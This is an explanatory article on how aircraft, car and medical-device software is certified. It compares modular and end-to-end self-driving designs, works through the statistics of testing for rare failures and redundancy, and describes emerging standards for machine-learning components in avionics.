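# Safety Certification and Modular AI: Aviation, Cars, Medical Devices and General-Purpose Agents

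## What are safety certification and modular design?

Safety certification is a formal finding that a product meets a set of safety requirements, usually made before the product is sold or used. Aircraft, cars and medical devices all depend on certification, and all run on software, some of which engineers now train on data instead of writing line by line. Modular design means building such software from separate parts with defined interfaces, so that engineers can specify and test each part alone. An end-to-end system is trained as a whole to turn raw input into action, without being divided into such parts.

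### Who certifies what

In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies safety in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the EU. These government agencies approve the design of an aircraft, an engine or a piece of equipment, and they approve its software as part of that design.

Cars are certified under two different models, which the European Transport Safety Council compares in its *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*. In the EU, an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone may market it (type approval). In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and sell them without prior approval. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), states in its *Importation and Certification FAQs* that the transport department does not approve any vehicle as compliant and that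 responsibility lies with the manufacturer. NHTSA does run its own compliance tests.

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) certifies medical devices, reviewing submissions through several routes before the devices are sold. EU law sorts devices into four risk classes based on their inherent risks and intended purpose, meaning the use the manufacturer declares. A 2025 proposal published by the Council of the EU explains that, depending on the class, the manufacturer may have to bring in an independent assessor, called a notified body, before putting the CE mark on the device.

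### Laws, regulations and standards

A law creates the duty, and an agency writes regulations under that law to supply the detail. The US vehicle safety statute, for example, requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles comply with the applicable federal standards. Despite their name, the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards are regulations and bind every carmaker.

Committees of engineers and other interested parties write voluntary technical standards by consensus, and these standards have no legal force of their own. Medical device makers can choose whether to follow a standard unless a regulation incorporates it by reference, according to the FDA's *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment*. A maker that follows a recognised standard can file a declaration of conformity and may then need to submit less test documentation. The EU offers a stronger incentive. Once the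 Commission has published the reference of a "harmonised" standard, a device that follows it is legally presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised standards*. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Harmonised standards for medical devices* explains that makers who don't follow these standards must document compliance in some other way.

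Aviation has the same arrangement for software. The industry standard is DO-178C, called ED-12C in Europe. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes it as an acceptable means of showing compliance, though not the only one. The European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), allows alternatives only if they give an equivalent level of software safety and the agency approves them.

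The standard is voluntary in the sense that a company may set it aside if it can persuade the authority to accept its own safety argument instead. Failing to meet a standard written for hand-coded programs does not by itself make a neural network illegal, but it does mean that the maker cannot use the usual way to get approval.

### The vocabulary of evidence

The three industries ask for similar kinds of evidence, under slightly different names. An automatic emergency brake, which stops a car when an obstacle appears ahead, can illustrate each kind. The figures in the examples are invented.

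| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity level | A grade that sets how strict development and testing must be, according to the harm a failure could cause | The braking command gets a strict grade, the warning chime a lax one |
| Hazard analysis | The systematic listing of what could go wrong in a defined use, with its severity and likelihood | The brake fires on an empty motorway and a lorry hits the car from behind: severe, but rare |
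| Verification | Checking that a product meets its specification | A bench test shows full braking within the specified 0.2 seconds of an obstacle signal |
| Validation | Checking that the specification meets the real need | Track trials show whether 0.2 seconds is quick enough when a child runs out |
| Traceability | A documented link from each requirement to the design, code and tests that fulfil it, and back | An auditor can go from the 0.2-second rule to the code and the test, and from any line of code to the rule behind it |
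| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting | A dossier argues that the brake is acceptably safe on paved roads at up to 130 km/h |

Aviation software is graded from Level A, the strictest, downwards. The grade depends on how severe a failure would be, so engineers can set it before anyone writes code. It also affects the approved design data, which at Level D does not include the source code, as the FAA notes. When developers modify a program, they have to work out what the change affects and what to verify again, which is hard without traceability, a map from requirements to code.

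Definitions of the safety case vary a little. *Safety case* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, ties the argument to "a specific application in a specific operating environment". For an automated car, that environment is its operating domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds its makers designed it for. The safety engineer Philip Koopman also wants the argument to be compelling, comprehensible and sound, so test reports alone are not enough.

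### Rules about process and rules about behaviour

Some certification rules govern how a company develops a product. DO-178C, the clearest example, lists objectives for each stage of the software's life, activities that would achieve them, and the evidence needed to show that the developer has met them. An auditor could check most of this without a flight test. The rationale is that nobody can test software exhaustively, so confidence has to come partly from the discipline of the people who built it.

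Other rules set requirements for how the finished product performs. US vehicle standards set a minimum threshold of performance that a vehicle or piece of equipment must attain (NHTSA, 2020). Under such a rule, a tester drives the car at a dummy and records whether it stops, regardless of what kind of software controls the brakes.

The two approaches apply very differently to learned systems. A process rule that requires tracing requirements to code works only if each part has requirements and code that implements them. A performance test can be run without either, but it covers only the situations somebody thought to test, and open traffic contains many others.

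The newest rules for automated cars mix the two. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which require audited safety management and performance at least equal to that of a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) includes the record of a March session in which Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. In Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm found no quantitative performance thresholds in the draft and no requirement to use any particular technology.

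### One driving system, built two ways

Suppose a car comes up behind a parked delivery van on a narrow street while a cyclist approaches from the other direction.

A modular self-driving system works in four steps, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lays out. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, such as a stationary van and a moving cyclist. Prediction forecasts where each will be over the next several seconds. The planner then chooses a course of action and produces a path, for example to slow down, wait behind the van and pull out once the cyclist has passed. Control converts that path into steering, throttle and braking commands. Engineers can read the data that passes through the interfaces between these steps. If the car pulls out in front of the cyclist, they can use the log to find out whether perception missed the cyclist, prediction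 misjudged the speed or the planner chose badly. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) names this ability to pinpoint a faulty module as the main advantage of the design.

The interfaces also lose information. Kapse (2026) points out in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that a perception module typically reports an object as a box and a label and drops the surrounding context. If the van's door is ajar and the driver is about to step out, that information may never reach the planner. Errors also pass from one module to the next, so a misread traffic light becomes a bad plan. And the modules can be optimized for different goals. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that engineers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with good planning.

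The end-to-end version turns camera images and a route instruction into a path. Its makers train it on recordings of human driving, or by trial and reward, without specifying an intermediate list of objects or a forecast. In principle it can use the open door, since no interface has filtered it out. But when it pulls out in front of the cyclist, the engineer has the images, the path and a very large set of learned numbers in between, which do not show whether the network missed the cyclist or detected it and misjudged the gap.

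The idea goes back at least to ALVINN, a road-following vehicle from 1989. It fed a 30-by-32 grid of camera pixels and an 8-by-32 grid of laser range readings through 29 hidden units to 46 output units, which indicated how sharply to turn. Many current systems instead output a path or a series of waypoints. A path gives another program, or an engineer reviewing the event later, much more to examine than a steering angle for the next instant.

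### Designs in between

Few systems now match either description exactly. Guan and colleagues call the term "end-to-end" overloaded, because many systems with that label contain maps of occupied space, object representations or safety filters. They count a system as end-to-end if its makers train its internal structure for the final driving task, however much structure it has. Some networks also learn side tasks such as detecting objects or estimating depth, which *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) credits with making them more interpretable and robust. But a readable side output is weaker evidence than a true interface, because the network may display a correctly detected cyclist and still choose its path without using that detection.

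Hybrid designs combine a learned system with conventional software that checks, limits or replaces its output. In July 2025, John Li, an analyst at the market-research firm IDTechEx, wrote in the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Is End-to-end the Endgame for Level 4 Autonomy?* that he believed even companies claiming an end-to-end network will have kept conventional algorithms for some tasks. He gave no inside evidence, but his argument is a useful caution against taking the "end-to-end" label at face value.

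The modules in a modular system can be learned rather than written by hand. For example, a system can consist of four neural networks with a fixed format for what passes between them. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes the prevailing design in roughly these terms, as a modular architecture in which AI takes over more and more of the individual modules. Engineers can inspect the interfaces in such a system but not the contents of the learned modules. Whether they can certify a learned perception module is a separate question from whether they can certify a system with no modules, though much of the public argument treats the two as one.

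### The levels of driving automation

How much safety evidence a car's software needs depends heavily on who counts as the driver. The usual scale for driving automation is standard J3016 from the engineering body SAE International, which defines six levels. At Level 0, the car offers at most warnings and momentary interventions. At Level 1, it continuously assists with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a human must be available to take over on request. At Level 4, it needs no human driver within a limited service area, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere.

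The most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3, where driving passes from the human to the system. At Level 2 the human is "fully responsible for driving the vehicle", according to NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, even if the car is steering, accelerating and braking by itself. An SAE chart reproduced in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) adds that this holds even when the driver's feet are off the pedals and they are not steering.

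A level describes the role that the design assigns to the human, regardless of what the human actually does. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control engaged is still the driver. The levels also don't depend on architecture. A company could deploy the same end-to-end network as a Level 2 feature with a supervising human or as a Level 4 service without one, and it would face very different demands for evidence. SAE never intended the levels to set those demands. Its original summary, *Automated Driving*, described them as "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal".

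### The claim about planning

One claim linking certification to modular design is that certification keeps planning in separate, checkable parts, because evidence is easiest to produce for such parts. This is good for safety, since someone can inspect an explicit plan before the machine carries it out.

Part of the claim is empirical and concerns how the rules affect engineering. Ullrich and colleagues give this part some support. They write that fixed interfaces let engineers secure each service independently and update it without securing the whole system again, provided the service performs to its specification. They also see safety concerns about AI growing in monolithic designs that lack modular validation. Li asked how a company could prove that an end-to-end network is safe and complies with regulations. Rules such as the UN regulation, whose draft mandated no technology, count against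 this part of the claim. Modular designs were also the norm in driving research for engineering reasons, such as easier debugging and division of labour, so their prevalence alone is weak evidence of regulators' influence.

The other half concerns safety itself. A car revises its path many times a second, so checking it on the road requires another program, a runtime monitor, that watches the planner and takes over when a limit is crossed. The monitor can check a path from an end-to-end network as easily as one from a separate planner if it has its own view of the road to check against, so inspection may not require full modularity. Full modularity may also not be enough to make the car safe. Ullrich and colleagues warn that when modules depend on one another in both directions, the car can behave wrongly even though every value crossing an interface is permissible.

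The claim could extend to general-purpose agents, which are AI systems that pursue many kinds of goals with many tools. They also make plans, often in readable text or code, and they usually act slowly enough for a person to read the plan before any step takes effect. But they have no single declared use, which is the starting point for a hazard analysis, an integrity level and a safety case.

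## Why does certification reward separable components?

Producing safety evidence for a whole machine costs more than producing it for one small part with its own requirements and tests. The rules for aircraft, cars and medical devices therefore give makers a reason to split their software into parts, mostly without mentioning modular design. Splitting helps in five ways. A statistical problem underlies all five: nobody can run a complete product long enough to show by testing alone that it is safe from the rarest and worst failures.

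### Five incentives

A modular design lets engineers assign requirements to each part. They start from a hazard, such as a car that doesn't stop for a pedestrian, and work down to what each part must do to prevent it. Perception might have 0.3 seconds to report the pedestrian, the planner 0.1 seconds to order a stop, and the brakes 0.2 seconds to reach full force. Each team then has a target it can test without waiting for the others. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues) summarises a 2024 seminar where safety specialists from several industries described such a requirements tree as the basis of all conventional assurance.

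Separation also lets makers limit the strictest work to the parts that need it. They can develop less critical parts to a lower integrity level if they show that a fault there cannot spread. DO-178C in aviation, ASIL decomposition in cars (an ASIL is a car function's integrity level) and segregation under the medical software standard IEC 62304 all allow this in some form. Makers cannot separate parts this way within a single end-to-end network. Its functions share the same learned parameters, so makers cannot class some parameters as less critical than others.

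With separate parts, engineers can trace each test to a requirement, so a failed test shows them where to look. Learned software weakens this link because engineers write requirements about pedestrians, while a network processes statistical features of pixels. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that, for many complex systems, engineers may be able to close this "semantic gap" only through repeated validation and rewriting of the requirements. The gap also affects a learned perception module inside a modular car, though there it is confined to perception.

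A fourth incentive is that separable components can make a changed system easier to recertify. If a maker replaces the brake controller and its interface stays the same, the maker can retest the controller, run a few checks on the whole car and reuse the rest of the old evidence. Retraining an end-to-end network to handle cyclists better may change how it behaves at traffic lights, so in principle every earlier test result is open to doubt. Even in modular systems, reusing evidence depends on the parts interacting in simple ways. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, compare careless improvement to reinforcing one part of a mechanical structure, which can shift the strain to another part not designed to take it.

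Finally, suppliers can certify parts separately, or at least test them before the customer's product exists. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, gives the example of curtain airbags. Engineers test in a laboratory how fast an airbag inflates at various temperatures before they crash-test whole cars. The supplier can offer the same part, with much of the same evidence, to several carmakers.

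### How long would testing take?

All five incentives would matter less if a company could run the finished product until its safety was beyond doubt. A short calculation gives the time this would take.

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). A tester who has seen no failures wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below λ. The test must therefore be long enough that a system as bad as λ would get through it at most 5% of the time:

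e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, which gives T ≥ ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

In civil aviation, the most familiar target is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini note that even this rate leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But with λ = 10⁻⁹, the formula requires 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one machine running day and night, or 34 years on ten thousand.

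Two papers published in 1993 concluded that testing alone cannot feasibly show that a system meets extremely low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. They calculated that a tester should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure when testing one unit, or 114 years when testing 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which evidence updates an observer's prior belief. An observer who starts with no opinion and watches a system run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. Even odds of another 10⁹ hours therefore require 10⁹ hours of failure-free observation.

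Finding and fixing bugs during testing doesn't help much, because the frequent bugs get fixed early and the remaining ones are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from one program's debugging record and estimated that reaching the aviation target would mean removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so testers have to build up confidence in the repaired version again.

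The same calculation requires less testing for cars. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, working in miles instead of hours, found that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would need 12.5 years. At that speed, the human death rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly 300 times the aviation figure. The comparison is loose, because the driving figure counts deaths from all causes and the aviation figure counts a type of system failure, but it explains why road testing can show more about the safety of cars than flight testing can about the safety of aircraft.

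If testing cannot supply confidence at 10⁻⁹, other evidence has to. In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, someone who wants to believe after 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours must already have believed it was close to a million before testing. Makers justify that initial belief with evidence that the design is simple, differs little from a trusted predecessor, and keeps its dangerous functions in small, separate subsystems. Nearly all of this evidence is easier to produce for individual parts than for a whole system.

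It is not proof, though. The aviation software guidance of the time set no numerical error rates for software, because its drafters did not trust any method to measure them at the level required. Littlewood and Strigini paraphrased this as requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a look back after twenty years, still found little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices work. The developer of an end-to-end network can fairly object that its modular competitor has not demonstrated a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ either, but the competitor has followed a process that regulators have come to trust, partly because earlier, similarly built products have done well.

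### What splitting buys

One kind of splitting changes the sum itself. Suppose two channels can each keep an aircraft safe, so that an accident happens only if both fail on the same flight. Testers have shown that each channel fails at most once in 100,000 one-hour flights. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ per flight

By the 3/λ rule, each of the two channels needs 300,000 failure-free hours, which a bench of 100 units could complete in about four months. Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour directly on the combined system would take 30 billion hours, 50,000 times as long as both channel tests together.

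Aircraft makers have used the idea for decades. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs on different processors controlled the slats and flaps, which are movable surfaces on the wing. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnected and the crew could land using backup procedures. A wrong command would get through only if both programs made the same error at the same time.

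This multiplication applies to redundant channels, whereas the perception, prediction, planning and control stages of a modular self-driving car form a chain. If a serious error in any stage can cause a crash, the stages' failure rates add up. To keep the whole chain below 10⁻⁹ per hour, each of the four stages would need a rate of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and testing one stage to that level would take 12 billion hours. Dividing the driving task into stages therefore does not by itself reduce the hours of testing, though it makes requirements, debugging and changes easier to manage. A second channel that can prevent the accident when the first fails does reduce the testing, even if the first is an end-to-end network.

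Engineers can combine evidence from a chain of parts by modelling how failures in each would affect the whole. The model's accuracy is limited by how well it describes the interactions between parts. Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation*, another NASA paper, that an accurate analysis is feasible only when few components interact and their failures affect one another in simple ways. Littlewood and Strigini add that the model usually comes from the design, so it misses whatever the designers overlooked.

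### Channels that fail together

Multiplying 10⁻⁵ by 10⁻⁵ is valid only if one channel's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. For hardware that wears out, separate power supplies and housings make this a reasonable assumption. It is harder to justify for software, which fails because somebody made a mistake, since different people can make the same mistake.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss it. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and checked the answers against a program they had already tested extensively.

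Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student remembered the case where the angle between them is zero but forgot the case where it is 180 degrees. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

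Knight and Leveson had studied one small program, and they concluded only that the independence assumption could greatly overstate the benefit of redundancy, not that redundancy was useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, and its results support that conclusion. The agents wrote programs from the same specification, and 48 passed the entry test. Joint failures occurred on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Grouping the programs in threes and taking a majority vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but with independent failures the average would have been below one.

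A joint failure rate that is far too high can also go undetected. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions of a program that each fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour and fail together at 10⁻⁷, a thousand times more often than independence would predict. A tester could run them for a century and probably never see a joint failure. Ruling out such a rate by testing would take the enormous number of hours that using two versions was meant to avoid.

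Designers can respond by making the channels different in kind and limiting the reliability they claim for either. A car might pair a learned planner with a short hand-written braking rule that uses its own radar. These two have fewer ways to fail together than two networks trained on the same recordings, although heavy snow could still make both fail. Troubitsyna and colleagues caution against claiming diversity without proof that the channels are dissimilar enough, and they list the integrity of redundant learned components as an open research question. Under British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s, assessors could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked. Plant designers who needed greater reliability had to add a separate mechanism.

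### Which incentives need a modular inside?

Some of the five incentives require a boundary inside the learned system, while others require only a boundary around it.

| Incentive | What a maker needs in order to benefit | Can an end-to-end network qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Allocating requirements to parts | A function narrow enough to specify | Yes for a narrow task such as emergency braking; hardly for driving as a whole |
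| Confining strict work | Protection against the less strictly developed part's failures | Yes, if an independent monitor can catch its dangerous outputs |
| Tracing tests to requirements | Tests linked to required behaviour and, under some rules, to the code that produces it | Yes for behaviour; no for a link to code |
| Retesting only what changed | Parts that do not affect one another except through known interfaces | No, though a fixed version avoids the problem |
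| Certifying suppliers' parts separately | A stable interface around the product sold, and ideally a good record in earlier products | Yes, if the whole network is the part |

The clearest argument for a modular design is that developers can retest only the component they changed. Developers of an end-to-end network can either freeze it after approval and stop improving it, or rerun the complete set of tests after each change. Rerunning every test was once very expensive, but it gets cheaper as simulation gets cheaper. If a full rerun takes one night, the modular design keeps its advantage only for what the simulator cannot test.

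Engineers can't trace requirements down to the code in any learned network, because its millions of learned parameters have no individual purposes to document. Splitting the network into smaller learned modules doesn't change that.

For functions with the strictest safety requirements, a monitor around the network may matter more than modules within it. According to Troubitsyna and colleagues, guarding learned components with conventional ones seems to be a way to gain confidence in every industry represented at the seminar, especially aviation. They also note that this loses much of the benefit of the learned system's ability to generalise to new situations. A monitor that brakes whenever the network does something its rules don't cover will also block good manoeuvres that nobody wrote a rule for. Loosening the monitor's limits reduces the safety evidence it provides.

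### Can fleets and simulation do the same job?

Some experts at the seminar expected that, for the foreseeable future, makers would establish the integrity of learned systems by experiment rather than by rigorous training and testing processes. On this view, dividing a system into components is a substitute for data, useful when data were scarce. A company that can drive hundreds of millions of miles, or simulate billions, can measure the whole system's safety directly and doesn't need to infer it from the components.

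This is already happening for common kinds of crash. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same places, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. Waymo says it was driving over 4 million miles a week at an earlier stage of its growth. The table applies that pace to Kalra and Paddock's figures. The fourth column shows the distance needed to demonstrate a rate 20% below the human one, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

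| Outcome | US human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to match it | Miles to show a 20% lower rate | Time for that at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million | 4 months |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million | 9 months |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion | Over 50 years |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety through test driving before releasing the cars. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars, and a commercial service accumulates miles about ten times as fast. Large improvements are also much easier to detect than small ones. By the same kind of calculation, developers of a fleet that caused a fifth as many deaths per mile as human drivers would have an almost 90% chance of showing that it was safer within about 580 million miles. Driving that far would take under three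 years at Waymo's earlier pace.

Safety is still hardest to demonstrate for deaths. The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies, and one death raises the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo's main comparison includes deaths under "serious injury or worse" and gives no separate figure for them. In a single city, even serious injuries can be too rare to compare. Waymo found significant reductions in airbag and injury crashes after 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 30% chance of having no such crashes.

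Fleet data collected over several years also normally cover many versions of the software, and combining the miles assumes that no update made the car worse. Troubitsyna and colleagues note that it is tempting to discount a crash on the grounds that the next version has fixed the cause. Most of the miles also come after release, too late for an authority that has to approve the product beforehand. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a system safety mailing list by a researcher who had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues, suggests asking how much driving adds to the claims a developer could already support. The researcher points out that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that justify some confidence before it drives. This approach combines fleet data with design evidence, so a developer with stronger design evidence needs fewer miles.

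Simulation can supply test hours before release. Ten thousand simulators, each running a hundred times faster than real time, would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. Butler and Finelli recognised that accelerated testing could demonstrate extreme reliability for slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, showing a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission takes 1.3 years. They did not think this would work for flight controls, because these process ten or more inputs a second and 1990s computers could not run them much faster than real time. A program that reads X-rays is closer to the slow case, but testing it this way requires knowing the right answer for every image.

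Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt was now about the test equipment and the oracle, the mechanism that decides whether each result is correct. For a car, the simulated streets may also lack some of the dangers of real ones. Suppose that once in 10 million hours a car meets a dangerous situation that the simulator leaves out or gets wrong. Three billion simulated hours without a failure then cannot support a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and finding out how often such situations occur takes real driving.

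A large fleet can measure failure rates down to about 10⁻⁷ per hour without breaking the system into components. That range covers crashes, injuries and, with longer observation, deaths on the road. Ten thousand vehicles in constant use log 88 million hours a year, enough to support a claim of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour if no failures occur. To support a claim of 10⁻⁹, even a million cars driven for an hour a day would need eight years on unchanged software, and every aircraft maker's fleet is smaller than that.

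## How does aviation certify software learned from data?

No airline fleet can fly enough hours to measure the rarest software failures, so aviation authorities judge flight software mainly by how its developers built it. Developers start from something the aircraft must do, such as lighting the way to an exit, and work down to tests of individual lines of code. Neural networks fit the early steps of this process but cause problems in the later ones, which rely on a person having written out what each piece of code should do.

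### From aircraft function to code

Engineers use three linked documents. They use ARP4761A, a guide to safety assessment, to list the ways each aircraft function could fail and rate the consequences. They use ARP4754B, a guide to developing aircraft systems, to divide the functions among systems, then among items of hardware and software, and to give each item an integrity level from A to E. DO-178C lists what a software developer must show at each level.

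In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) work through the first certification steps for ADIMA, a learned system that identifies the devices connected to an aircraft's shared computer from their electrical properties. The devices in their case study are LED lamps. If ADIMA gets a lamp's colour wrong, nobody is in danger. Reporting a broken lamp as healthy is a major failure, because the lamp stays dark while the system records it as lit. If ADIMA mistakes another device for a lamp and sends current through it, the device could catch fire, which they rate as catastrophic. Cabin lighting gets level D and emergency lighting gets level A, although the recognition task is the same.

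| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | Objectives needing an independent check | Coverage that tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Each condition alone changes the outcome (MC/DC) |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Each decision goes both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Each statement runs |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |

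The biggest step is between levels D and C. At level D, developers test the program against its high-level requirements and skip most checks of the detailed design and code. From level C upwards, they must also write low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information, and trace these to the code. Much of the evidence that developers cannot produce for a neural network is therefore required only at level C and above.

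Programs of different levels can share a computer through partitioning. The operating system gives each program its own memory and slots of processor time, so a crash or an endless loop in the cabin lighting program cannot disturb the emergency lighting. But partitioning does not protect a level A program from acting on a wrong number that a level D program sent it.

To illustrate the coverage column, suppose a program is required to sound a warning when the landing gear is up and the aircraft is low, but the programmer has typed "or" instead of "and".

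| Test | Gear up? | Aircraft low? | Correct result | Result with the "or" mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Warning | Warning |
| 2 | Yes | No | Silence | Warning |
| 3 | No | Yes | Silence | Warning |
| 4 | No | No | Silence | Silence |

Test 1 alone runs every statement, which is enough for level C. Adding test 4 makes the decision come out both true and false, which is enough for level B, but the two tests still don't expose the mistake. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 2 show this for altitude, and tests 1 and 3 show it for the gear. Either pair exposes the mistake. With *n* independent conditions, MC/DC takes at least *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ.

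Developers have to write these tests from the requirements and measure coverage afterwards. Code that no test has reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or functionality that nobody asked for. In hand-written software, coverage is useful mainly for finding these problems.

### Where a neural network breaks the chain

The first steps of certification work as usual for a network that finds the runway in a camera image. Engineers can rate how serious it would be if the network reported the runway in the wrong place, and they can write a high-level requirement for its accuracy at a given distance, in daylight, with visibility above a given minimum.

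Next, they would write low-level requirements, but nobody can list the rules for identifying a runway from pixels, which is why they use a network. A set of labelled images replaces those rules. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe the intended behaviour as emerging from training instead of from "shall" statements. The three are engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace.

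The code that runs a trained network mostly multiplies and adds numbers in a loop, and developers can trace and test it under DO-178C as it stands. But the same loop could run a good runway detector, a bad one, or a network trained for a different task. These networks differ in their weights, the numbers set by training, and developers can't trace an individual weight back to a requirement.

Coverage fails for a related reason. Every input passes through all the neurons, so, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single test can reach 100% coverage. The network also has few "if" statements for MC/DC to examine. If most of the training images showed a hangar beside the runway, the network might come to rely on the hangar. A reviewer could find that dependence in a hand-written program, where it would be a line of code without a requirement, but in the network it is spread over thousands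 of weights, and testers will find it only if they try an airfield without a hangar.

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the body that writes Europe's technical standards for aviation, set out these problems in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021). The committee reviewed the existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems to see whether developers could use them for machine learning. It concluded that the traditional methods do not give enough confidence on their own. Besides requirements and traceability, its concerns include gaps in the training data, unintended behaviour, and the difficulty of connecting a component with statistical error rates to systems designed around definite ones.

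### A learned part inside a conventional system

The same committee is now writing the missing standard, which will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The draft leaves the existing documents in place and adds a layer for a "machine learning constituent". SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, defines this as one or more models plus the data processing they need to run, which developers treat as a single entity for assurance. For the runway detector, the constituent would include the code that crops and rescales the camera image.

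The process around the constituent stays conventional, with system engineers giving it requirements and an integrity level as they would any other part. Developers build the constituent itself using a new life cycle, which the committee draws as a W. Conventional development follows a V, running down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The W joins two Vs. Developers first specify, train and verify the model, then implement it in avionics and verify it again. They need the second verification because they train the model on powerful computers and deploy it on small ones, and the conversion can change its outputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that developers can check for this only once the model is running in the larger system.

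The scheme does not limit how large a constituent may be, so a company could treat an end-to-end flying system as one constituent. The company would then have to write requirements for the whole flying task, and the constituent would take the level of the worst failure it could cause, almost certainly A. The first issue of ED-324 only goes up to level C, so it almost certainly would not cover such a system. ADIMA could use that issue for cabin lighting but not for emergency lighting.

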